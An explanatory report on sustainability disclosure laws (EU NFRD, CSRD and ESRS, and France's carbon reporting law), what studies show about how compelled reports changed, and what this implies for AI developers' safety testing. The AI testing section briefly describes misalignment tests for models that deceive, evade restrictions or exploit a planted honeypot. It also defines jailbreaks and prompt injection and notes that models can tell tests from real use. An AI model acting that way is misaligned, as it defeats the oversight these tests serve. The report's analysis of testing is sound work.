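# Sustainability disclosure laws and whether compelled publication changes what AI developers test

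## What disclosure laws ask of firms, and the question for AI testing

A disclosure mandate is a law that requires a firm to publish specified information. The United States began using such laws to improve food safety in 1906 and to curb financial malfeasance in 1933, according to Weil, Graham and Fung's *Science* article *Targeting Transparency* (2013). Such laws have since become common. The same researchers counted 133 that the federal government adopted between 1996 and 2005, according to The American Prospect's review of their book on the subject.

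Two more recent groups of mandates concern sustainability and artificial intelligence (AI). Sustainability laws, such as the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), require companies to publish their carbon emissions and other effects on people and the environment. AI laws, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, require developers of the most capable AI systems to publish information about how they manage severe risks. Researchers have had more than a decade to study sustainability rules, but the AI laws are so new that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how they will affect developers' practices (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Much of the evidence on how compelled publication affects firms therefore comes from outside AI.

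### Why governments compel publication

According to Weil and colleagues, governments turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. A regulator that sets a limit must decide how much of something harmful to allow, then defend and enforce that figure. A disclosure mandate leaves that judgement to other people. Investors can sell the shares of a firm whose figures worry them, customers can buy elsewhere, and rivals can advertise a better record. Regulators can later use the information to write stricter rules. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, for example, required calorie counts on American menus to enlist both diners and restaurants in reducing obesity, but did not limit what a dish could contain.

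The economic case for disclosure laws rests on the fact that firms know things outsiders do not. A firm may withhold useful information because publishing it costs more than the firm gains, even where the public would gain a good deal. Buyers may also lack a baseline for comparing products.

Publication changes what a firm does only if people see the information, understand it and let it affect their choices. The firm must then notice the change and respond in a way that serves the law's purpose. Weil and colleagues call this sequence an "action cycle" and conclude that many policies fail to complete it. Readers may not care, or may have no alternative supplier. Firms may misread the reaction, or raise the published measure without improving the underlying outcome. Partial disclosure can also do harm. Hospitals that must report some aspects of patient safety may let unreported risks grow,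 or discourage high-risk patients from coming.

Some American chemical companies, once they had to disclose their toxic pollution, took steps to reduce it before the public or the press had responded. The prospect of publication can be enough to make managers act. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, a research review by Christensen, Hail and Leuz, treats changes in firms' own behaviour as a possible consequence of a mandate, alongside effects on capital markets and on people other than investors. ("CSR" stands for corporate social responsibility.) A change in what a firm does, as opposed to what it reports, is a real effect if the mandate caused it.

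### Measuring, publishing and improving

A law can require firms to measure something, to publish the measurements, or to improve what they measured. Public debate often treats these three separate duties as one.

| Duty | What it could mean for a chemical plant | What it could mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Meter every chimney and keep the readings on file | Test each model for knowledge of biological weapons and keep the results on file |
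| Publish | Report yearly releases, using whatever data the plant has | Publish the results of whatever tests the developer has run |
| Improve | Keep releases below a set limit | Withhold a model until its safeguards withstand a set level of attack |

The American law on toxic releases, *42 USC 11023*, is almost purely a duty to publish. It dates from 1986 and applies to manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees that make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or otherwise use more than 10,000 pounds. Each plant must file an annual form stating how much of the chemical entered the air, water or land and how it treated its waste. A senior official must certify that the form is accurate and complete, and the government publishes the data in a public database.

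The same law expressly imposes no new duty to measure. Plants may use data they already collect under other laws and, where none are readily available, "reasonable estimates". The section also sets no limit on releases, so a plant that doubles its pollution still complies if it reports the larger number. Other laws, such as a ban on mercury in food, require improvement without relying on publication.

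When firms are allowed to estimate their pollution, a reported fall can come from a new filter or a new way of estimating, and readers may not be able to tell which from the form alone. A duty to publish can also lead firms to do things the law never required, as the chemical companies' early cuts illustrate. For AI, the first question is whether a duty to publish changes measurement itself, by leading developers to test more or differently.

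### How developers test AI models for safety

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Before releasing a new model, the large developers run enough tests to fill hundreds of pages. Three kinds of these tests concern severe harm.

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could help someone do, or could do by itself. Testers may check whether it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research. Tests for misaligned behaviour look for things a model tends to do that its developer or user would not want, such as deceiving people or evading restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes a test in which the model works on difficult hacking problems and can exploit a honeypot, a temptation planted by the testers. Tests of safeguards measure how well the protections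 around a model hold. Testers try jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which hide hostile instructions in material the model reads.

Some of this work uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and some is red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the model and adapt their methods to it. Developers run most of the tests themselves and invite outsiders to run some. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports testing by the research group METR of how far the model could speed up AI research.

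Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly change what a test finds. Two developers can both truthfully write that they red-teamed a model for jailbreaks even if one put in a small fraction of the other's effort. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a reassuring result may not carry over to deployment. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), testers cannot yet show that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability or tendency.

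Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for tools other than disclosure when no agreed metrics exist or when nobody can communicate the risk clearly. This is a problem for AI disclosure because "low risk" may not mean the same thing in two developers' reports, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does in two companies' reports, at least in principle.

Developers publish most of what outsiders know about this testing in two kinds of document. A system card, which some developers call a "model card", accompanies a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Within these areas, it separates the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a risk level from "additional informational assessments".

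A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models, and it applies to the whole company. It usually centres on "if-then" commitments, under which the developer will apply certain protections if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability. When a developer releases a model, it applies the framework and reports the result in the system card. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It therefore released Claude Fable 5.1, the version of the same model for general use, with additional biological safeguards. According to the card, Anthropic holds this judgement "with some uncertainty", and much of what system cards contain is similarly uncertain.

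Frameworks differ in the risks they cover. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared in early 2026, OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, and Nvidia's included large-scale unlawful discrimination. There were no standardised external audits of whether companies followed their frameworks.

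Most of this began as voluntary practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and system cards had become customary without any law requiring them. The argument for requiring disclosure was that voluntary practice had left large gaps. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) listed testing before release among the areas where the public lacked information. They favoured a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information to clear standards and independent parties can check their claims.

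### Testing scope and presentation

The central question is whether a law that requires AI developers to publish information about their safety testing changes the testing itself or only how they describe it.

Testing scope means which risks a developer tests for, on which models, at what stage and with how much effort. Suppose a developer has never checked whether its models can manipulate people on a large scale. A law then requires it to publish the list of risks it assesses, and the omission looks bad beside a rival's list. If the developer responds by building a test and running it on its next model, its testing scope has widened. The scope would also change if the developer began testing models that only its own staff use, moved a test from the week before release to an earlier point in training, or doubled the time it gave its red team.

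Presentation means how a firm selects, words and arranges what it publishes, while the underlying activity stays the same. The summary at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, includes two findings from a set of tests run without the extra safeguards that the company applies in its products. The model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models compared, and it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. A developer that rewrote such a summary to lead with the helpfulness finding and moved the refusal finding to page 150 would change only its presentation.

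It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has changed what it tests or only what it publishes. A new chapter on manipulation in a system card may describe a new test or an old one that the developer had not published before. When a chapter disappears, the developer may have dropped the test or only stopped publishing the results. A revised safety framework is even weaker evidence of a change in testing, because it describes what a company plans to do. Several developers added sections on manipulation or misalignment to their frameworks in 2025, but these additions count as a change in testing scope only once somebody runs the tests.

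Even if a publication requirement only leads developers to describe their existing tests more clearly, readers can make better decisions, and their reaction may in time push a developer to test more. The requirement could also reduce testing, if a developer that must publish bad results decides not to look for them. A system card could get longer in any of these cases, so added length does not show whether testing has changed.

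### Estimating what a law changed

Researchers who can observe conduct directly still need to know what firms would have done without the law. Studies of sustainability rules usually estimate this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in firms under a rule with the change in similar firms not subject to it.

Take some invented numbers. Before a law takes effect, the firms it will cover emit 100 units of carbon dioxide a year on average. A few years later they emit 88. It would be tempting to credit the law with the whole fall of 12, but cleaner electricity or a weak economy may have lowered everyone's emissions over the same years. Comparable firms outside the law went from 100 to 95, a fall of 5. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls:

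(100 − 88) − (100 − 95) = 7 points

The estimate assumes that both groups would have moved alike without the law, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe whether that is true, because the law did take effect. If the covered firms were larger and already under pressure from investors, for example, they might have fallen to 91 anyway. The law's true effect would then be 3 points, and the estimate would be more than double that. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the law. A close match supports the assumption but cannot show that the groups would have kept moving together.

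The comparison firms must also be unaffected by the law. If some of them cut emissions because they expect to come under it soon, their fall from 100 to 95 includes part of the law's effect, and the estimate of 7 is too low.

The method is difficult to apply to AI developers. Bengio and colleagues counted only 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A law that covers the leading ones at the same time leaves few similar companies to compare them with, and those few may well copy what the covered companies do. The covered developers were also expanding their tests before the laws arrived, as their models grew more capable, so their lists of tests would probably be longer in 2026 than in 2024 even without a mandate.

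## What the European rules require companies to measure and publish

Large companies in the European Union have had to publish sustainability information since financial year 2017. The EU began with the Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD) of 2014, replaced it in 2022 with the far more detailed Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), and cut the CSRD back in 2026. Member states must write both directives into national law.

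### From broad topics to detailed standards

The Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD) applied to "public-interest entities" with more than 500 employees, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Each had to publish a yearly statement on the environment, social and employee matters, human rights, and corruption and bribery. For each topic, the company had to describe its policies, their results and its main risks, and report the performance indicators relevant to its business.

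The company chose those indicators itself. A cement maker could publish its total carbon emissions or its emissions per tonne of cement, which can fall while the total rises. Companies could follow any recognised national, European or international framework, and the guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued in 2017 were not binding. The directive also contained a "comply or explain" clause. A company with no policy on a topic, such as a clothing retailer without one on conditions in its suppliers' factories, could satisfy that part of the law by giving a clear and reasoned explanation for having none.

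The CSRD replaced the NFRD because, according to its recitals, many reports left out information that investors and others considered important, and readers often could not compare or trust the information that was reported. The CSRD extended the reporting duty to all large companies, listed or not, and to most smaller listed ones. A company counted as large if it met two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover and more than €25 million in assets. The NFRD had covered about 11,000 entities and the CSRD was to cover nearly 50,000, according to a history of the rules by ZAYAZ. Companies already under the NFRD had to report first, starting with financial year 2024, according to *Scope of application of the CSRD* by Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF.

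Every company under the CSRD must use the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). EFRAG, a non-profit association that advises the Commission, drafts the standards, and the Commission adopts them as law. The first set, from July 2023, contained two general standards and ten covering climate change, pollution, water, biodiversity, resource use, the company's own workforce, workers in its value chain (its suppliers and the businesses that handle its products), affected communities, consumers and business conduct. Each standard breaks its topic into data points, such as a tonnage of waste or a description of a policy. The climate standard specifies which emissions figures to publish, so a cement maker that reports on climate change can no longer choose its own.

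### How a company decides what is material

A company reports on a topic only if the topic is "material". A topic is material if the company's actual or potential impact on people or the environment is significant, or if the topic could significantly affect the company's finances. The EU calls this principle double materiality. A mine that pollutes a village well may have to report on water even if the pollution never costs the owner anything.

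EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the revised main general standard, sets out the procedure. As a hypothetical example, a furniture maker has 3,000 employees, a turnover of €700 million and two factories, and buys timber and upholstery from suppliers in a dozen countries.

The company first lists its impacts on people and the environment, along with the financial risks and opportunities it faces from sustainability matters. The standard includes a list of topics to work from. If the company has a material impact that no standard covers, it must devise its own disclosure.

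The company then assesses each item on the list. It judges harm that is already happening only by severity, which depends on how serious and widespread the harm is and how hard it would be to repair. For harm that might happen, it also considers likelihood. It judges a financial risk by its likelihood and possible size. The standard does not require numbers, but suppose the furniture maker scores severity and financial size from 1 to 5, multiplies by the probability where an event is uncertain, and sets its threshold at 3.

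| Matter | Impact score | Financial score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions from gas-fired drying kilns | 4 (already happening) | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | Report |
| Flooding of the riverside factory | None | 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 | Report |
| Forced labour at an upholstery supplier | 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | Report, despite the scores |
| Varnish solvents leaking into the river | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | Omit |
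| Loss of old forest felled for timber | 2.7 (already happening) | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | Omit |

The kiln emissions pass both tests, while the flood risk passes only the financial one. Forced labour scores below the threshold because the company thinks it unlikely, but the company still reports it because the standard puts severity ahead of likelihood for potential harm to human rights.

The furniture maker now looks up the data points for climate change and for workers in its value chain, and reports those that would matter to readers' decisions. It leaves out pollution and biodiversity, as it generally must. EFRAG's draft had said that a company "is not required to" report immaterial information. *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) explains that the European Commission changed this to "shall not". Exceptions include data that another law requires,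 but the company must label such data clearly.

### Where judgement decides what companies measure

Managers choose both the threshold for reporting a topic and the formula for scoring it. The furniture maker scored the loss of old forest 2 for seriousness, 1 for extent and 5 for difficulty of repair, because a felled old forest takes centuries to return. The average, 2.7, was below the threshold, so the company did not have to report on biodiversity. It would have had to if it had used the highest score, 5. EFRAG notes that any one of the three characteristics can make a harm severe, which favours using the highest score, but the standard prescribes no formula.

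The solvent leak's probability of 0.5 may be only the factory manager's opinion. The company may never have sampled the river, and the standard does not require it to. A company must use "reasonable and supportable information" that it can get "without undue cost or effort", but it need not search exhaustively. It can use regional or sector averages for its suppliers without contacting them. It can also settle a whole topic "top-down", from its business model, sector and locations, if the answer is evident without assessing individual impacts.

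A company can therefore judge pollution immaterial partly because it has no data showing harm, and the CSRD then gives it no reason to collect any. If the furniture maker had sampled the river and found solvents, the leak would have counted as an actual harm with a score of 4, and the company would have had to report it.

The standard does require managers to use what the company already knows from its risk management, and to consider every year whether significant changes could affect their conclusions. They must also disclose the judgements that most affect the report. The furniture maker cannot lower its score for a varnish leak until its planned containment tank is in place and likely to work. It also cannot offset the loss of old forest with trees it plants elsewhere.

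Once a topic passes, the rules can make a company produce figures it never had. Climate change is the clearest case. The furniture maker must report its Scope 1 emissions (directly from its own kilns and vehicles), Scope 2 emissions (from the energy it buys) and Scope 3 emissions (from the rest of its value chain). For many other measures, a company may report on only part of its business if reliable data for the rest would cost too much, but this exception does not cover its total emissions.

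The company may still estimate its suppliers' emissions. Suppose it spends €60 million a year on upholstery and multiplies that by an average of 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro to get 24,000 tonnes. If it then negotiates a 10% discount, its reported emissions fall to 21,600 tonnes, although its suppliers burn as much fuel as before. If a supplier switches to solar power, the estimate does not change. A company can therefore meet a duty to measure with a figure that does not reflect what it or its suppliers do.

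### What companies must report and what they may withhold

No environmental or social topic is compulsory for every company, not even greenhouse gas emissions. The closest thing to a fixed minimum is the general information on how a company governs and manages sustainability matters. EFRAG calls these disclosures "fundamental in nature" and expects them to produce material information for every company. Under the 2023 standards, a company must describe how it assessed materiality "in all instances", according to EFRAG's comparison of the old and new texts (2025). Those standards also require a company that judges climate change immaterial to explain why in detail. For other topics, a brief explanation is enough, according to Ciferi's guide for auditors.

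Companies may also withhold some material information. The CSRD originally let member states permit this in exceptional cases, for impending developments and matters under negotiation. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the CSRD, gives companies a broader right to omit trade secrets, classified information, and information whose release would endanger someone's privacy or security.

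In exceptional cases, a company may also omit information if publishing it would seriously damage its commercial position. It must first conclude that publishing the information in another form, such as a total for the whole group, would not avoid the damage. Readers must still be able to get a fair understanding of the company's main risks and impacts. For every kind of omission, the company must disclose that it has used the exemption and reconsider the decision each year. Readers will therefore know that something is missing if the furniture maker withholds the recipe for a new low-solvent varnish, but they get no such notice if nobody sampled a river.

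Companies may leave out some information temporarily. In its first three years of reporting, a company that cannot get all the information it needs from its value chain may instead explain how it tried to get it, why it could not and what it will do next. After that it must use suppliers' data or estimates. For their first four years of reporting, companies that start with financial year 2027 can also leave out numerical estimates of how sustainability matters will affect their finances.

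### The 2026 cuts

In February 2025, before most companies had published a first CSRD report, the Commission proposed to limit the law to large companies with more than 1,000 employees. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, estimated that this would remove about 80% of the companies covered (Albuquerque, 2025). In April 2025, the EU delayed the start date by two years for companies that had not yet begun to report.

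The final directive narrowed the reporting requirement further than the proposal did. From financial year 2027, a company must report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The directive has been in force since 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law.

A Commission official put the share of companies removed from the CSRD at about 85%, leaving around 6,500, according to *CSRD Revisions and Digital Reporting* (2026) from XBRL, a non-profit that maintains a digital format for company reports. Shortly after the political deal in December 2025, National Law Review's *Edging Closer to CSRD Clarity on Scope* (2025) had suggested that only 5 to 10% would remain. On the official's figures, the narrowed CSRD covers fewer companies than the NFRD did but requires far more of each.

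| | NFRD | CSRD as adopted in 2022 | CSRD from financial year 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Public-interest entities with more than 500 employees | All large companies and most smaller listed ones | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover |
| Approximate number | 11,000 | Nearly 50,000 | 6,500 |
| How companies choose what to report | Own choice of indicators within broad topics | Double materiality, then the 2023 ESRS | Double materiality, then the revised ESRS |

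Many of the first companies to report have between 500 and 1,000 employees, so they started with financial year 2024 but will drop out in 2027 under the new limits. Under the directive, member states "may exempt" companies below either new limit for financial years 2025 and 2026, and Accountancy Europe (2026), a federation of accountants' associations, also describes this as a choice for member states. A listed company with 700 employees can therefore stop after one report if its government grants the exemption, but must publish two more if it does not. In July 2025 the Commission gave all the first reporters a smaller relief, letting them omit from their reports for 2025 and 2026 the same information they could omit for 2024, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission adopts “quick fix” for companies already conducting corporate sustainability reporting*.

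On 3 July 2026, the European Commission adopted revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) that cut mandatory data points by over 60% and total data points by over 70%, according to its *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026). The total fell further because the revision also removed every voluntary data point. The revised standards entered into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*. Companies may use them a year early if they state which version they chose.

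Some of the changes give managers more room for judgement. The Commission added that the top-down approach lets companies "avoid unnecessary work", and gave them more discretion over whether to consider the places where they operate. That could matter for the furniture maker, since the same solvent leak does more harm in a small river than in a large one. The 2026 directive also abolished the Commission's power to write standards for individual industries. Such standards could have specified the data that every furniture maker or chemical plant should consider. The Commission may still publish guidance on the topics likely to be material in an industry, but companies need not follow it.

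### The case for and against the cuts

The Parliament and Council justified the narrower scope by citing a report on European competitiveness that called sustainability reporting "a major source of regulatory burden". They argued that the largest companies have the greatest impacts and can best absorb the cost. Smaller companies had also received disproportionate requests for data from large customers that had to report on them. Companies with up to 1,000 employees now have a legal right to refuse requests that go beyond a shorter voluntary standard.

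According to the Commission's summary of EFRAG's analysis, the revised standards would cut reporting costs by an average of 34%, saving about €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031. Savings in the value chain would raise the total to about €4.7 billion. EFRAG calculated these figures for the larger group of companies covered by the Commission's original proposal, so the totals probably overstate what the companies still covered will save.

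The main argument against the cuts is that investors, lenders and the public will know less. A bank that lends to a chemical company with 800 employees can no longer expect a report comparable to other borrowers' reports, and may have to collect the data itself. Size also doesn't reliably indicate impact. A smelter with 300 employees may pollute far more than a consultancy with 5,000, yet the consultancy might have to report when the smelter does not.

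EFRAG concluded that the shorter standards would not significantly affect the people who use the reports. But it assessed the benefits to those users mainly in words, because such benefits are hard to quantify. This makes it difficult to weigh the lost information against the savings, which are estimated in euros. The Parliament and Council require the Commission to report by 30 April 2031 on whether to extend the law to more companies again, taking into account both investors' need for data and the effect on competitiveness.

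Many companies had argued that the rules were too complex and burdensome, according to To Vima's *EU officially changes sustainability reporting and due diligence rules*. It is hard to tell how much their arguments mattered, because the European Commission already had its own target of cutting companies' administrative burdens by 25% (*Commission welcomes political agreement on Omnibus I simplification package*, 2025).

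Still, the episode shows that a company can reduce its reporting burden by lobbying to change the rule. Suppose reporting would cost a company with 800 employees €300,000 a year. It could save part of that by using cheaper estimates or by judging more topics immaterial, but an exemption would save all of it. A trade association can spread the cost of lobbying across its members. The people who would have read the reports are more scattered, and each usually has less at stake.

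A company that expects to be exempted before a disclosure law applies to it has reason to put off buying meters and hiring staff. Most of the companies removed from the CSRD's scope in 2026 had never had to publish a report under it, and those that prepared early had paid for measurements that the law never required of them.

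## How mandatory rules changed sustainability reports

In France, nearly half of the private companies subject to a carbon reporting law never filed a report. Where large European companies have reported under detailed standards, their reports have become longer and easier to compare, but the evidence that they have also become more specific is weaker.

### Compliance with France's carbon reporting law

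The French law Grenelle II, adopted in 2010, requires every company in mainland France with more than 500 employees to publish a report on its greenhouse gas emissions. The report must explain how the company calculated its emissions, set targets for reducing them and describe a plan to meet those targets. Companies upload the reports to the public website of ADEME, the government's ecological transition agency. They had to file their first report by the end of 2012 and update it every three years, but a 2015 amendment extended the interval to four years.

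Bourveau, Garel and Romec (2024), in *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure*, matched the uploads to a database of company accounts and identified 2,124 private companies above the size limit. They left out listed companies because investors often press those to report anyway. Between 2014 and 2021, only 1,137 of the private companies (about 53%) filed at least one report. Of those, 68% filed only once, although most should have filed at least twice.

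Companies risked little by ignoring the law. The 2015 amendment introduced a fine of €1,500. In 2019 the maximum rose to €10,000 for a first offence, about 0.003% of the average non-filer's annual sales. Bourveau and colleagues found no evidence that the agency or the courts actively enforced the law. In 2023, after the period they studied, France raised the maximum to €50,000.

Filing rates rose with size, from about 20% among the smallest tenth of companies to about 70% among the largest. Large companies can more easily afford the work and face more outside pressure to do it. In the researchers' statistical analysis, companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely to file, perhaps because they had more to hide. The raw rates are less clear-cut, at about 75% in manufacturing and utilities, slightly above 50% in transport and about 30% in education and health. If heavy emitters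 do file less often, the published reports make French industry look cleaner than it is.

The reports themselves had large gaps:

| Content | Share of the 1,546 reports |
|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | 100% |
| Action plan for Scope 1 emissions | 97% |
| Target for Scope 1 and 2 emissions | 96% |
| Method of calculating Scope 1 emissions | 52% |
| Scope 3 emissions | 47% |
| Uncertainties in the calculations | 43% |
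| Which parts of the company the figures cover | 25% |

Almost every company said it had a target and a plan, but three-quarters of the plans for Scope 1 emissions contained no numbers for judging progress. Only 2% mentioned an external audit. Among the companies that filed at least twice, those that had announced larger cuts tended to make larger cuts. Bourveau and colleagues warn against crediting the law for this, because weak enforcement made filing close to voluntary and the repeat filers were probably already committed to reducing emissions.

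### Companies that reported only when compelled

The NFRD also gave companies wide discretion and had little visible enforcement. To see how reluctant companies used that discretion, researchers compared companies that waited until the NFRD required them to report on sustainability with companies that had started shortly before.

They started with the 497 companies subject to the directive in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large European companies, and collected their reports for 2012 to 2020. A company counted as reporting only if it published a sustainability report that followed a recognised framework, either separately or integrated with its financial report. Many companies had reported throughout the period, which left no earlier year for comparison, and 173 never reported. The main analysis therefore covered 40 companies that started reporting early and 37 that reported only once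 compelled.

The researchers wanted to know how much of the new text was boilerplate, meaning standard wording that could appear in any firm's report. They used three readability formulas rather than searching for stock phrases. One was the Gunning Fog index, which rises with sentence length and the share of long words. For each company, they compared the last financial report before it began sustainability reporting with its financial and sustainability reports, taken together, from the first year after. On all three formulas, the compelled companies' text became harder to read relative to that of the early starters, whose scores did not change significantly. The researchers took this as a sign of boilerplate, reasoning that companies with bad news to hide write obscurely.

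Readability is a rough measure of boilerplate. "We care about our people" is easy to read but could appear in any report, while a precise account of how a chemical plant treats its waste may need long words and sentences. The result shows that companies compelled to report wrote less clearly, but not necessarily that they said less.

Share prices provide a separate test of whether the reports informed investors. The gap between the prices at which people offer to buy and sell a company's shares tends to widen when some traders know much more about the company than others. After companies began reporting, this gap narrowed by 0.135 on the study's scale for the early starters and widened by about 0.011 for the compelled companies. The researchers interpret the widening as a sign that compelled reports left investors less equally informed, but it is so small that investors may simply have learned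 little from them.

The two groups also differed before anyone reported. A company with a good record has more reason to publish early, so the study cannot show that the same company would write a worse report if forced to. It does suggest that a law extending voluntary reporting to reluctant firms will get less from them than the volunteers provided.

### Longer reports, easier comparisons

The CSRD gave companies much less freedom to choose the format and measures in their reports. The first reports under it, published in 2025, were about 30% longer than the same companies' earlier ones and less promotional, according to Trellis' *Lessons learned from 1,100 CSRD reports*, an interview with the accounting researcher Maximilian Müller. Some companies moved the promotion elsewhere. Bayer, for example, put its CSRD data in its annual report and published a separate "impact report" in the older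 style. EY, an accounting firm that sells checks of these reports, similarly found in its *CSRD Barometer* (2025) that 200 early reports seemed designed more to comply with the rules than to communicate a strategy.

The growth did not continue into the second year. *Evidence from the DAX40* (Großkopf, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of reports from 34 of Germany's largest listed companies. The second reports were about 5% shorter on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. They had fewer repeated sentences and more tables and numbers. Some changes in content resulted from the rules. Mercedes-Benz stopped reporting on 17 disclosure requirements by using temporary relief that the EU had granted in 2025, while Fresenius stopped reporting on five after reassessing which topics were material.

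An experiment suggests that the standard format made reports easier to use even though they were longer. Wagner (2025), in *Standardization, AI, and the processing costs of sustainability disclosures in the field*, recruited 172 people, mostly current or former students, and gave each the sustainability reports of three airlines, three cement makers or three steelmakers. Wagner randomly assigned participants reports from either before or after the CSRD. They had up to 30 minutes to work out which company had the lowest emissions, which had the lowest emissions intensity and which had the most ambitious climate target.

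People who read the CSRD reports answered questions 15% more accurately and took about as long, even though the environmental sections had on average 3.7 times as many pages. The benefit was concentrated among people with more experience of investing and company reports. Access to a chatbot that could search the reports made no significant difference, though newer AI models might do better. Wagner chose industries whose companies had already disclosed their emissions before the CSRD, so the gain came from how companies presented information rather than from first-time disclosure of emissions.

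Climate also has the most established measures. Companies are harder to compare on topics where they must first decide what is material. Collevecchio (2025), in *How Companies Are Responding to the CSRD*, read the first CSRD reports of ten large Italian and French companies in full. Most scored each matter for likelihood and severity, usually from 1 to 5, but some treated a combined score of 2 as material while others required as much as 8, so one company would report a harm that scored 5 and another would omit it. Few companies explained their scales, so readers often could not tell whether a topic was missing because the problem was smaller or because the threshold was higher.

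The ten companies listed from 26 to more than 100 material impacts, risks and opportunities. They wrote little about workers in their supply chains or the communities they affect. They mostly described good effects on people, such as training schemes, as actual and bad ones, such as discrimination, as potential. But they described most of their environmental harms as actual. Collevecchio suggests that companies have become used to acknowledging pollution, while admitting to social harm may still feel like confessing an ethical failure. Ten companies are too few to establish a general pattern, but their reports show how much presentation can vary under a detailed standard.

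### Vague commitments and published plans

Standard formats do not prevent vague promises. *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity* (Bax, Paterlini and Valentini, 2026) examined reports from 2020 to 2024 by companies in the EURO STOXX 50, an index of the largest companies in the euro area. The study used ClimateBERT, a language model trained on text about climate change, to find sentences describing a company's climate commitments or actions and classify them as specific or non-specific. For example, "We will cut emissions from our kilns by 30% by 2030" would be classified as specific, and "we are committed to a greener future" as non-specific.

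Companies' promises became slightly vaguer under the CSRD. The median share of non-specific commitments rose from 55% before the law to 59% in its first year. Companies also wrote more soberly about the climate. Sentences about climate opportunities had outnumbered those about climate risks, but in the first CSRD reports the two were about equal at the median company.

Readers may get more information even when a higher share of commitments is vague. Suppose a company made 100 commitments before the CSRD and 130 after, in line with the growth in report length. At the median shares, the number of specific commitments would rise from 45 to 53, and the number of vague ones from 55 to 77. Readers could hold the company to more specific commitments, but those would be harder to find. Bax and colleagues had only one year of CSRD reports and no comparison group, so they could not separate the directive's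 effect from other changes over the same years.

The most favourable account comes from Frank Bold, an organisation that campaigns for the CSRD. Its *Research sheds light onto companies’ first year sustainability disclosures* summarises a review of 100 large companies' first CSRD reports, in which 54% outlined a climate transition plan and 73% reported targets for cutting emissions. The share of companies that described their impacts on people and the environment was 94%, up from 15% in a similar sample a year earlier.

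Frank Bold released the review shortly before a European Parliament committee vote on narrowing the CSRD, and used it to argue for more guidance instead of deregulation. It has also criticised the revised standards for weakening requirements on emissions, microplastics and human rights, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Frank Bold's advocacy does not make its counts wrong, and the review reported many failings. Only 15 of 56 companies explained what could prevent them from carrying out their transition plans, such as dependence on carbon-intensive products. About 15% left out categories of Scope 3 emissions typical for their industry.

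Frank Bold concludes that the CSRD is "driving meaningful change in practice", but a count of published plans cannot establish this. A cement maker can publish a plan to replace its coal-fired kilns by 2035 without having ordered a new one. It may also have written the plan before the CSRD existed and published it only when the standard required it. The rise from 15% to 94% is stronger evidence of an effect on reports, because the CSRD specifically requires companies to describe their impacts and a change that large is hard to explain by differences between the samples.

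### Why recorded problems can rise

In *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues (2026) found that journalists and campaigners caught more companies making misleading claims under mandatory disclosure, the opposite of what we would expect if the rules made companies more honest. They followed 7,939 listed companies in 53 countries from 2007 to 2021, during which 27 of the countries began to require disclosure on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Their record of misleading claims came from RepRisk, a company that collects reports of corporate incidents from the media and other public sources. One of these claims was Ryanair's, which had called itself Europe's "greenest and cleanest airline" before a campaign group ranked it among the continent's ten largest emitters.

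In an average year, 3.9% of companies had at least one such incident. A difference-in-differences comparison with companies in countries without a mandate estimated an increase of 1.1 percentage points after a mandate. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the increase appeared soon after the rules took effect.

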